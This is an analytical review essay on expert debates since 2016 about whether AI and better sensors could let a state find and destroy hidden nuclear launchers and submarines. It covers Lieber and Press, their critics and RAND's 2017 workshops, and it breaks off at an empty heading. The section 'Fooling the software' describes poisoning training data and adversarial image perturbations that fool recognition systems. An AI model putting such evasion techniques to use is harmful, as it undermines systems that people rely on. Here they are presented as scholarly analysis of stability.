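# Expert assessments since 2016 of how AI affects nuclear deterrence

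## Nuclear retaliation and the task of finding hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat does little to deter an attacker who can destroy those weapons first, so nuclear states have spent heavily on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Since about 2016, experts at think tanks, research institutes and unofficial meetings have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could take that ability away from a state. They mostly have in mind machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They worry that it could help one state find another's hidden nuclear weapons quickly enough to destroy them.

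### Retaliation, protection and stability

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy so much of an arsenal that retaliation fails. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green point out in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that an attacker can plan to destroy only most of an arsenal and then block or endure retaliation from the rest. They add that experts often disagree about how much damage is unacceptable, so there is no agreed number of surviving warheads that counts as a second-strike capability.

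States protect an arsenal by hardening it (for instance, putting missiles in underground concrete silos), by concealing the weapons or moving them about, and by having many weapons of several kinds, so that no single method of attack reaches them all. Hardening has lost much of its value. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that missiles are now so accurate that even very strong silos no longer protect what is inside. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, say this is why states moved to submarines and mobile launchers. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. A missile submarine does the same under water, where the sensors and the physics are different.

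According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, mobile launchers are easy to destroy but very hard to locate for long enough to hit, while silos have known positions but take almost a direct hit to destroy. China and Russia have mobile launchers; the United States, Britain and France do not. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, observes that in peacetime most of a country's weapons are in places its enemies already know, including the garrisons of its mobile launchers, and that only a handful of submarines at sea are in unknown positions. The launchers can leave their garrisons and scatter when a crisis begins, so the search is hardest when fear of war is greatest.

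Whether better searching would make war more likely is a question about strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race to build arms. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, warns that the term has no single uncontested definition. Geist and Lohn divide it into three kinds. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a confrontation does not push leaders to escalate, deliberately or by mistake. Geist and Lohn define arms-race stability as the absence of military inequalities that one side could exploit, while Chyba defines it as rivals having reason to avoid cycles of action and reaction in building weapons. Chyba also treats deterring a deliberate first strike as part of crisis stability.

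These conditions can conflict. A promise of large, automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack, yet Geist and Lohn call the same promise "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when forces are moving and accidents are more likely. If a state believes its rival can track its launchers, whether or not the rival can, it may build more of them, which feeds an arms race. It may also allow commanders in the field to fire without an order from the capital, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before it lands. In 1983 a Soviet warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. A government committed to launch on warning has only minutes to discover such an error.

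### From collecting data to striking

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must collect data on the area where it operates, detect an object there, identify it as a launcher, track it, pass its location to a weapon, and strike before the launcher moves. Software could help at nearly every step, but more at some than at others.

Satellite images have become far cheaper to collect since the 1980s. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites, first launched in 1986, with the SkySat satellites that the company Planet now operates. A SPOT satellite cost $200 million to build and could show details of about ten meters. Two of them could photograph a given place once a day. A SkySat costs less than $5 million and shows details of half a meter, and the 21 in orbit pass over a given place six times a day on average.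 Planet plans up to thirty visits a day. Six visits a day leave gaps of about four hours, in which a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could cover 160 kilometers. Thirty visits would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometers. Cloud and darkness lengthen the gaps for ordinary cameras.

A mobile missile launcher seldom travels alone, so an attacker can collect more than photographs. Long and Green describe the convoy around a mobile intercontinental missile: a command vehicle, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, a large fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle, all of which may communicate by radio. Paul Bracken adds, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), that most countries separate the missile's launch crew from the crew that handles the warhead, which requires more messages. An attacker can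 intercept these messages, break into security cameras, or plant ground sensors that look like rocks and detect vibration, heat and magnetism. Autonomous vehicles would help mainly with collecting this kind of data. An autonomous drone can stay over a patrol area for a long time without risking a pilot, if air defenses do not shoot it down. Long and Green thought this feasible over countries with limited defenses, such as North Korea, and much harder near China's coast.

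Detection means noticing a candidate, such as a truck-sized object on a forest road that was empty that morning. Identification means deciding what the object is. Machine learning can help most with these two steps because they consist of sorting enormous numbers of images and signals. Automatic target recognition software picks out objects such as launchers in images or other sensor data. Armed forces wanted it for decades before the technology came within reach, and in 2018 Geist and Lohn still judged what the launcher hunt required "forbiddingly difficult". Sensor fusion makes identification easier by combining data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of where things are. An object that looks like a launcher is a better candidate if a missile crew has just used its radio at the same location.

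Tracking means linking one sighting to the next, and here the terrain favors the attacker. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads could carry it, and on such a road it would probably go forward or back rather than turn off into the woods. Long and Green put great weight on the slow mapping of these habits. A crew's radio report that it has reached "Location XYZ" is useless until long observation has tied the phrase to a particular launching site. Machine learning suits this kind of work, but it needs records that the attacker must have gathered before the crisis.

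Before a weapon can be fired at a newly found location, someone has to judge the evidence, a leader has to order the strike, and planners have to give the weapon a new aim point. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis for the US Air Force, which found that better procedures could cut the time for retargeting ten silo-based Minuteman missiles to just under twelve minutes. Software can shorten the planning, but whether it can or should shorten the deliberation is a separate question.

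Geist and Lohn note that even if the attacker knows the launcher's exact position when it fires, the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. In ten minutes at 40 kilometers an hour, it can get nearly seven kilometers away in any direction the roads allow. The attacker must cover that area with several warheads, fire from close by, or use a weapon that corrects its course in flight. Better recognition of launchers in satellite images doesn't help with this unless the weapon receives updates or carries its own sensor.

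Small failure rates add up over the six steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step has a 95 percent chance of success against any given launcher. All six then succeed about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735), so about 26 of 100 launchers survive. Perfecting identification alone would lower that number only to about 23. The attacker also has to complete the sequence for all the launchers at nearly the same time, because the first explosion alerts the other crews.

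### Why recognition is hard

Even very accurate recognition software can produce mostly false alarms when the objects it looks for are rare. In another invented case, a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker's sensors pick up 100,000 truck-sized objects on its territory, including the launchers. The software detects 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects. It therefore flags 99 launchers and 999 fuel tankers, timber trucks and buses, so about one in eleven of the 1,098 alarms is real.

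Most flags are false alarms even when the software works as intended, because there are 999 other objects for every launcher. This is clearest when Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is expressed in odds. Before the software examines an object, the odds that it is a launcher are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 99, because the software flags 99% of launchers and 1% of other objects. The new odds are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

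A second sensor further raises the odds that an alarm is real, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates and checks the 1,098 flagged objects. It confirms 98 of the 99 launchers and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so about nine in ten of the remaining alarms are real. But if half of the original false alarms are decoys that fool both sensors, some 500 of them pass the second check, and only about one remaining alarm in six is real. Deception can thus undo much of the benefit of combining sensors, and *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) reports Edward Geist's view that AI may itself make deception more effective.

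Narrowing the search also reduces false alarms. If knowledge of the roads cuts the candidates from 100,000 to 10,000 without excluding any launchers, the first sensor alone gives 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

False alarms waste the attacker's warheads and time, but a launcher it misses may destroy one of its cities. If the attacker acts only when both sensors agree, it finds 98% of the launchers instead of 99%, and the probability of finding all hundred falls from 37% to 13%, assuming that the software's misses are independent of one another. If it acts on a flag from either sensor, it has a 99% chance of finding every launcher, but it also has nearly 2,000 false alarms to deal with.

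### An old aim

The United States was working on all of these steps in the 1980s. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985, and a presidential directive that July called for a program, "on an urgent basis", to attack what the Pentagon called relocatable targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, cited by Long and Green, the requirement was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

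The Pentagon sent its first report on the problem to the White House in 1986, and it survives, with many deletions, in a declassified file, Douglass's *Relocatable Targets*. John Douglass, a member of the National Security Council staff, wrote in his covering memorandum that two officials had told him privately they were embarrassed by the report's vagueness. The report was nevertheless clear that the existing ability to threaten such targets was limited and that there appeared to be "no quick fix". The Pentagon wanted better intelligence collection, near-real-time fusion of different kinds of intelligence, rapid replanning, rapid relay of new targeting data and better weapons. A planner today would want much the same things. In the meantime, the Air Force planned to send B-52 bombers to search by eye, in daylight, for SS-25s in selected operating areas.

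DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) in 1988. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the agency's AI program in those years, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe SAPE as an effort to prepare plans for nuclear war and update them even during an attack. It was meant to cut the time for revising the US war plan from generally eighteen months to three days, and the time for retargeting weapons from eight hours to three minutes. Geist and Lohn describe a more specific purpose, in which expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists) would turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers, and B-2 bomber crews would carry out the plans. Roland and Shiman's short description does not mention launchers, but the two accounts are compatible, since attacking moving targets requires fast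 retargeting.

SAPE was meant for planning the strike, so other systems had to supply the reconnaissance. One candidate was a stealthy high-altitude drone that would have followed launchers in real time, but the Cold War ended before it was ready and the government canceled it. Machine vision fared worse. Roland and Shiman count it among the greatest disappointments of DARPA's program because no algorithm could consistently turn the data into a coherent picture of the scene. Neural networks with many layers have since improved machine vision dramatically, and Geist and Lohn see this as a reason to think the old projects might now succeed.

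### Kinds of assessment

The United States still keeps secret how well it could track Soviet launchers by the end of the Cold War. The National Security Agency's history had two pages on the agency's contribution, but censors removed both. Long and Green infer from other evidence that the tracking had at least some success. Current capabilities are no less secret, so experts outside government have to rely on public sources, models and their own judgment.

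Some experts publish their assessments in workshop reports, which record what a group of invited specialists said. Geist and Lohn's report draws on three workshops that RAND held in 2017, with 15 to 19 people at each. Such a report can show where informed people disagree and why. It cannot measure how likely an outcome is, or what the profession at large believes, because the organizers chose who came. An edited volume, such as those published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gathers chapters by authors from different countries or disciplines and can show how experts in rival states view the same technology. Each author is responsible for only one chapter, so the volume may leave disagreements unresolved. A single-author analysis can follow one argument further than a group would. Bracken returned to his subject in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt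 for Mobile Missiles* (2020), which starts from the increasing ability of major powers to destroy moving targets. Lonergan declines to give a general verdict because AI has many military uses and deterrence takes many forms. Readers can check the reasoning in such works, but they learn little about how many other experts accept it. Track-two talks are unofficial meetings between experts from rival states, without government negotiators. Their published summaries can reveal what each side fears and which restraints it might be willing to discuss. The talks bind no government, and participants may have reasons to exaggerate or conceal their worries.

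## The 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce" and its critics

In spring 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber, of Georgetown University, and Daryl Press, of Dartmouth College, published "The New Era of Counterforce" in the journal *International Security*. They argued that the computer revolution was undermining hardening and concealment. Better guidance had made warheads accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, and better sensors were making it harder to hide launchers and submarines. Cuts in arsenals since the Cold War had also weakened redundancy. Lieber and Press used unclassified models of nuclear strikes, and they used geospatial analysis to work out how much of a country's road network particular satellites and drones can observe.

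Lieber and Press had made a related claim in 2006, when they wrote that the United States "could conceivably disarm" Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces with a first strike (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*). That claim rested on the accuracy of American missiles and the low readiness of Russian and Chinese forces. Austin Long and Brendan Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* later extended the analysis to mobile weapons, and Lieber and Press cite it on the tracking of Soviet submarines.

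### Long and Green on Cold War tracking

Long and Green begin with fixed targets. In the 1950s, most strategists at RAND believed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases in such a large, closed country. But American intelligence had already debriefed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had learned a great deal about where military sites were. From 1960, the Corona satellites photographed the whole country. Long and Green think that later experts were making the same mistake about submarines and mobile launchers.

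The evidence in "The New Era of Counterforce" is strongest on submarines. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. Hydrophones on the seabed gave the US Navy a Soviet submarine's rough position, and an American submarine then followed it, sometimes for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were following. The American advantage shrank during the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. Even so, David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew which ones were at sea.

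The Navy's daily report on Soviet submarines combined acoustic data with intercepted communications and satellite images. Long and Green describe a later, faster system based on such methods, the Real Time Regional Gateway, which American intelligence developed for the war in Iraq. It combined signals received on the ground, in the air and in space to locate an insurgent's telephone while he was still talking, and they see no reason it could not locate a missile crew's radio. They also reject the failed hunt for Iraqi launchers in 1991 as a guide to what is possible. But they take no position on whether an American disarming strike would have worked at any particular date. An attacker who had found every Soviet weapon could still have failed, because the Soviets could launch within minutes.

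### Accuracy and the 200 silos

In 1985 a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90%, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their own article. By then submarines could fix their position precisely before firing, and missiles had better guidance in flight.

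Suppose that an attacker faces 200 silos and that warheads fail independently of one another. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, one per silo leaves 20 silos on average (200 × 0.1), and two per silo leave 2 (200 × 0.1²). With the submarine warheads of 1985, which had a 9% chance, two per silo would have left about 166, and getting the number down to 2 would have taken 49 per silo.

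Firing 49 warheads at one silo would have failed anyway because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys another incoming warhead. Warheads had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's radiation, heat and blast. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, the debris formed a dust cloud that could destroy anything flying into it. That left time for about two warheads. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a shorter version published in January 2018, that accuracy has removed most of this problem. The problem comes from near misses, which leave the silo intact under a protective cloud. A hit destroys the silo, and a warhead that malfunctions usually never explodes near it. If near misses almost disappear, the attacker can assign more warheads to each target.

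The 2018 version puts a single warhead's current chance of destroying a silo somewhat lower, at roughly 80% for the best submarine warhead and 75% for a warhead on a land-based missile (up from 54% in 1985). In its model, a 1985 strike with two land-based warheads per silo left 42 of 200 silos intact, which matches a simple calculation (200 × 0.46² ≈ 42). It reports that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy all 200, but the same calculation leaves 12 or 13 silos at 75% and 8 at 80%. The 2018 result must therefore depend on other improvements the paper describes.

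The most important advance is probably the ability to reassign a failed missile's target to a spare within minutes. If the attacker notices every failure and fires one replacement, an 80% chance of success becomes 96%, and two such attempts per silo leave 0.3 silos on average. That assumption is generous, because a booster that fails soon after launch is easy to notice but a defective warhead may not be. Lieber and Press did not know whether American war plans made full use of the method. They also point to a new fuse that measures how far a warhead is off course and adjusts the height at which it explodes. They estimate that the fuse more than doubles the submarine fleet's ability to attack hardened targets.

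Lieber and Press present these results as the output of a model that shows the trend better than it describes any actual arsenal. A government that launches on warning could fire its missiles before the attacking warheads reach the silos. Having many missiles can also still protect a land-based force. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press themselves write that a major strike with current Russian weapons would leave many American land-based missiles intact because the United States has so many.

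### Why the dispute moved to location

An attacker has to find a weapon before destroying it, so the chances multiply:

chance of destruction = chance of locating × chance of destroying once located

An attacker is almost certain to locate a silo, so the overall chance of destroying it also rises from about 9% to 90%. The gain is smaller for a hidden weapon because the attacker may not find it. If an attacker has a 50% chance of locating a launcher and a 90% chance of destroying one it has located, the overall chance is 45%. A perfect weapon would raise that only to 50%, while raising the chance of locating the launcher to 90% would bring it to 81%.

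The chance of destroying a mobile launcher can't exceed the chance of locating it. An attacker that locates 90 of 100 launchers leaves at least ten intact, whatever weapons it has. The 9% and 90% figures are for silos, and destroying a launcher at a known position did not require the accuracy weapons had in 2017. But a launcher counts as located only if the attacker knows its position until the weapon arrives.

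Skeptics of disarming strikes had long said that the hard part was locating the weapons, and Long and Green quote the policy analyst Jan Lodal making this point. Lieber and Press agree, calling target intelligence "the biggest obstacle to effective counterforce", especially against mobile weapons. They think better sensing probably matters more than better accuracy for the survival of nuclear forces, but concede that its effect is harder to demonstrate with unclassified models.

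### Radar satellites, drones and North Korean roads

Much of the evidence on sensing in "The New Era of Counterforce" consists of five trends. Sensors now sit on more kinds of platform, including underwater drones and devices hidden on the ground, and they collect more kinds of signal. Many of them watch continuously, whereas Cold War satellites took snapshots as they passed overhead. The first Corona satellite could detect objects about 25 feet across, while commercial satellites now produce images with one-foot resolution. Analysts once waited weeks for canisters of film, but can now receive data almost immediately.

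Lieber and Press worked through one case, North Korea. They used commercial mapping software to estimate how much of the country's road network three kinds of sensor could monitor: radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud; drones flying outside North Korean airspace; and stealthy drones, which could probably fly inside it. They found that existing American satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that existing drones could watch the entire road network indefinitely. They consider the estimate low because it leaves out ordinary camera satellites, allied satellites and ground sensors.

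The drones matter more to this result than the satellites. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 60 kilometers in 90 minutes. North Korea is also a small country. Ludvik found the analysis impressive, but he points out that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that it cannot be applied directly to Russia or China. He thinks a reader could easily come away with an exaggerated idea of how exposed mobile launchers are.

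Observing a road is also only the first step toward locating a launcher, and continuous video of a whole country's roads is far more than human analysts could comfortably watch. AI would matter most here, yet Lieber and Press wrote very little about it. In the Belfer Center summary, AI is one item in a list of advances running from data processing to cyber operations, and Lieber and Press say only that each item "compounds the impact" of better accuracy and better sensors. They are slightly more specific about data processing, which they credit with separating faint signals from background noise and getting information to commanders quickly. Neither summary gives a figure for how reliably software could recognize a launcher. Their argument in 2017 and 2018 is about computing in general, and none of its numbers depend on AI.

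### Hiders and seekers

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered the 2018 version in a letter to *Physics and Society*. The journal also printed a letter by the physicist Alvin Saperstein and a reply by Lieber and Press. Carr and MacDonald accepted the technical point about accuracy but thought it had limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. The argument therefore depended on sensing, for which they found only "a catalog of broad 'technological trends'", all of them favoring the seeker. They argued that Lieber and Press had not compared seekers' better sensors with the improvements hiders would make in electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons.

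Lieber and Press had a good answer on silos. Many states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and run their forces from hardened command posts, and an attacker would target all of these. Their answer has since become stronger, because by 2023 China, which had relied less on silos, was adding silo-based missiles as part of a rapid expansion of its arsenal.

In their reply, Lieber and Press concede that countermeasures can defeat attempts to find or strike nuclear weapons, and conclude that rich countries will protect their forces more easily than poor ones. They maintain only that hiding has become harder. A launcher crew deep inside its own territory once had little to fear, but now it must time its movements around radar satellites and worry about roadside sensors. This is surely right, but hiding may still be manageable. Lieber and Press also cite a 1976 article by John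 Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin that listed the breakthroughs a successful disarming strike would require. They say that every one has since happened, but do not go through the list.

They made the comparison more directly in their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, arguing that the seeker is usually the richer state and that the hider must defend against many methods of detection at once. Countering one method can also leave the hider more exposed in another way. For example, a crew that stops using its radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. These are reasons to expect seekers to do well, but they are not the calculation that Carr and MacDonald wanted.

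MacDonald did part of that calculation himself in his MIT doctoral thesis (MacDonald 2021). He simulated groups of radar satellites searching for mobile launchers, modeled how uncertainty about each launcher's location grew between sightings, and planned nuclear attacks to cover the areas where the launchers might be. He simulated these attacks against both a peer of the United States and a weaker adversary. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Launcher crews could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or that they already had, so he thought radar satellites were unlikely to do much to undermine mobile missiles.

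The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned research proposal, explains most clearly why so many satellites are necessary. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher's crew that knows when the next one will pass can drive tens of kilometers during the gap and hide before it arrives. The searcher must then consider every place the crew could have reached, and the launcher's position becomes more uncertain with each further gap. Radar is also limited, since one mode detects only moving objects and another covers only a small area at a time. The proposal's findings are tentative, but they raise a serious objection to treating images taken 90 minutes apart as tracking.

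Lieber and Press could reply that other sensors fill the gaps. Long and Green had already made this argument against Li's 2007 study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, though he did not think their survival was guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal. Long and Green objected that he had considered only radar, leaving out intercepted signals, stealthy drones and ground sensors. The same objection applies to MacDonald's thesis. The objection is strong for North Korea, where drones might stay overhead. It is weaker for Russia and China, where air defenses would threaten the drones, and radar satellites would have to do most of the wide-area searching at night or under cloud. The nuclear forces of small, poorly defended countries are therefore in real danger, but the exchange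 does not prove that Russia's and China's are.

### Submarines

Saperstein, of Wayne State University, objected that Lieber and Press had not shown a significant threat to missile submarines. He wrote that, given the known laws of physics, no improvement in command systems or intelligence could prevent submarines that survived a first strike from launching a devastating retaliation. He concluded that the United States should keep relying on mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

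Lieber and Press replied that during parts of the Cold War, the United States had followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They added that the submarines it is building now will have to evade whatever sensors other states develop over the next 30 to 40 years, and that Russia and China face a harder task because the United States leads in undersea warfare. The Cold War example answers the strongest form of Saperstein's objection, that submarines are invulnerable by nature, but it does not show that any navy can do the same today, least of all against American submarines.

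In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters in *International Security*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue that Lieber and Press assumed that advances in listening and data processing would help submarine hunters again because they had helped before. A proper assessment, in their view, would begin with the maximum distance at which an American missile submarine can be detected by its sound. There is public material to start from, including a 1980s estimate of the noise an Ohio-class submarine emits. Lieber and Press had offered no such distance, and they gave none in their answer to Saperstein.

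Ludvik is more forgiving about the same gap. He notes that secrecy forces anyone outside government to use old data, so the article can show how vulnerable submarines once were and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now. The objection still holds for American submarines.

### The danger of the argument itself

Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), thought Lieber and Press had become more cautious since 2006, perhaps because Russia was keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers in the field. His main worry was that publicizing the vulnerability of Russian and Chinese forces encourages the most fearful analysts in those countries and so makes an accidental war more likely.

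He described two ways this could happen. Counterforce creates demand for large arsenals, since a few warheads can severely damage a country but an attack on its missiles, airfields and command centers takes many. It also gives the threatened side a reason to launch on warning. In 1995 a scientific rocket fired from an island off Norway set off a Russian alarm because it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could reach Moscow in about ten minutes. A Russian leader who considers an American surprise attack plausible is more likely to believe a future false alarm.

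Lieber and Press themselves warn that better counterforce may cause arms races and "dangerous deployment modes", but they disagree with von Hippel about whether restraint would help. They argue that the United States will anyway build the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces, because it wants them for conventional war, and that it might need them if an adversary such as North Korea began to use nuclear weapons. This argument explains why the capability will spread, but it is a weaker answer to von Hippel's proposals, because the United States could promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or give up the option of launching on warning, and still keep these sensors and weapons.

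Both sides also take for granted that vulnerability makes an attack more tempting. Ludvik cautions that it has always been doubtful whether small nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, and stronger states have considered destroying them, yet no such crisis has ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this mainly to the weaker side's conventional forces, but also to alliances, norms and geography. No crisis has tested how far these would still restrain an attacker that was confident of finding every weapon.

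### What Lieber and Press have said about AI since 2020

In 2023 Lieber and Press restated their thesis for the Atlantic Council in much the same terms, citing the accuracy of nuclear and conventional weapons and the ability to track nuclear forces by remote sensing. Their 2020 book has more on AI. According to Maren Vieluf's review, its chapter on survivability covers accuracy, remote sensing, data processing and communication, the same ground as the 2017 article. But Lieber and Press also warn that AI, quantum computing and cyber operations could weaken a state's ability to detect a first strike, or to order and carry out retaliation, even if its launchers stay hidden. They admit that the effect on warning systems and nuclear command and control is difficult to predict, and expect the danger to be greatest for countries with technically sophisticated adversaries.

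## The RAND workshops of 2017 on AI and nuclear war

In May and June 2017, soon after Lieber and Press's article appeared, the RAND Corporation held three workshops on how AI in particular might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. The specialists who attended disagreed about whether software could expose hidden missiles. Geist and Lohn published the results in April 2018, adding RAND's own figures on how many weapons it takes to destroy a mobile launcher.

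### Scenarios and participants

The first workshop met in Santa Monica on May 1, and many of its 16 participants were RAND researchers who worked on nuclear weapons or AI. The organizers thought international politics was easier to predict than AI, so they started from four political scenarios. In one, Russia gains a significant lead by the early 2030s after the collapse of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In another, China builds up to parity with both countries. The other two were smaller wars. In one, Pakistan uses short-range nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and in the other, a collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China.

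Participants worked out what weapons and surveillance systems each country would have, and looked for uses of AI that the country might want. They assumed the weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy weapons slowly, but that AI could change much faster. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a confrontation less stable. They also suggested that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter.

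Nineteen people came to the second workshop, in San Francisco on May 25. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The AI specialists included prominent figures from companies, universities and nonprofit organizations, and the security specialists included weapons experts from the US national laboratories. Of the 15 participants in the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on June 9, eight focused on nuclear issues, five on AI and two on military purchasing. Most of the AI participants worked on policy rather than research. Some of the group came from the Army, the office of the defense secretary and the State Department. The organizers asked the group what they would do about the problems raised at the first two workshops.

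RAND withheld the participants' names, and Geist and Lohn report no votes. They often write only that people "seemed to agree".

### Three camps

Geist and Lohn considered several paths for AI up to 2040. It might stall, improve steadily, advance suddenly but remain worse than people at some things, or become superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability. They concentrated on the two middle cases because, they reasoned, a stall would change little and a superintelligence would save or destroy humanity regardless of any decisions about missiles. They sorted opinion on the middle cases into three camps.

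The group called Complacents expects AI to make little difference to the nuclear balance. They think that even by 2040, software will not overcome missing data or tell launchers from decoys. They also tend to think that judging an enemy's intentions in a nuclear crisis takes such broad ability that a machine better at it than people would be better than people at almost everything. They pay more attention to technology than to strategy.

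Alarmists think AI will expose existing forces or otherwise upset the balance. Others in this camp would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Some participants had seen earlier attempts to write such algorithms, and the poor results had left them uneasy about the idea.

The third camp, the Subversionists, focuses on an enemy's ability to trick AI software, which can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. A country that can hide its launchers from an enemy's recognition software can trust its second-strike capability again. But a country may be more willing to attack first if it thinks it can stop an enemy's warning system from recognizing the attack.

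Complacents and Alarmists disagree about what AI will be able to do. Subversionists are concerned with what an opponent will do to it, so their view can be compatible with either of the others. The sizes of the camps are weak evidence of wider expert opinion. Geist and Lohn suspected that they had invited too few Complacents, because the engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their profession. That weakens their finding that participants overall thought AI could seriously undermine deterrence by 2040.

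The sharpest disagreement came at the second workshop, which split into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group disagreed. Its members included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes while another learns to detect them. This group argued that nearly all machine learning is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, which states could use to keep their launchers hidden. The nuclear specialists may have had more faith in AI because people see difficulties most clearly in their own field.

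### Fooling the software

Geist and Lohn describe three ways to subvert an AI system, including hacking the computer or its connections and corrupting the examples from which the software learns. An enemy can corrupt these examples without a break-in by behaving misleadingly when it knows that others are collecting data. For instance, a missile force might drive its launchers along one set of roads for years and keep another set for war. That would undermine the slow mapping of habits that Long and Green emphasize.

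The remaining method is to manipulate the input to a finished system. Researchers had altered digital photographs so slightly that people noticed nothing, yet the software put them in whatever category the researchers chose. A very simple hypothetical classifier shows how this can happen. It takes 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each by either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and reports a launcher if the total is high enough. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by only about 1, because most of the changes cancel. Someone who knows the signs can make every change push the total the same way, which moves it by 100. A human viewer would hardly notice either alteration. Real networks are far more complicated, but many small, coordinated changes can add up in them too.

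Someone altering images to fool an enemy's AI does not need the enemy's software. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow argued in 2016 that images designed to fool one model often fool another. Geist and Lohn infer from this that even a closely guarded system is vulnerable.

A launcher crew cannot edit the pixels in an enemy's satellite image, though, so it has to change the launcher itself. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lohn and Geist (2018) give the example of painting a vehicle before it is photographed. The paint would have to work from whatever angle and in whatever light the satellite photographed it, and it would do little against radar. Other sensors can be used to look for the disguise itself. In *Time Critical Targeting*, a study from the US Air Force's Air University, Marzolf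 describes hyperspectral imaging, which measures reflected light at hundreds of frequencies and is especially useful for telling real targets from decoys.

The crew also never learns whether the paint worked. Its government can test the design on its own software but can only guess how similar the enemy's software is. This is a serious problem for the optimistic version of the Subversionist argument, in which a state stops worrying because it is confident it can avoid detection.

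Officials at the third workshop preferred to attack the enemy's sensors and communications rather than its AI. They also discussed manipulating the software but reached no consensus, possibly because few of them knew the technical details. Attacking sensors avoids the uncertainty of relying on a disguise, because a satellite that stops transmitting has clearly failed. But a government that loses its satellites during a crisis may conclude that a nuclear attack is imminent.

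### How many weapons one launcher takes

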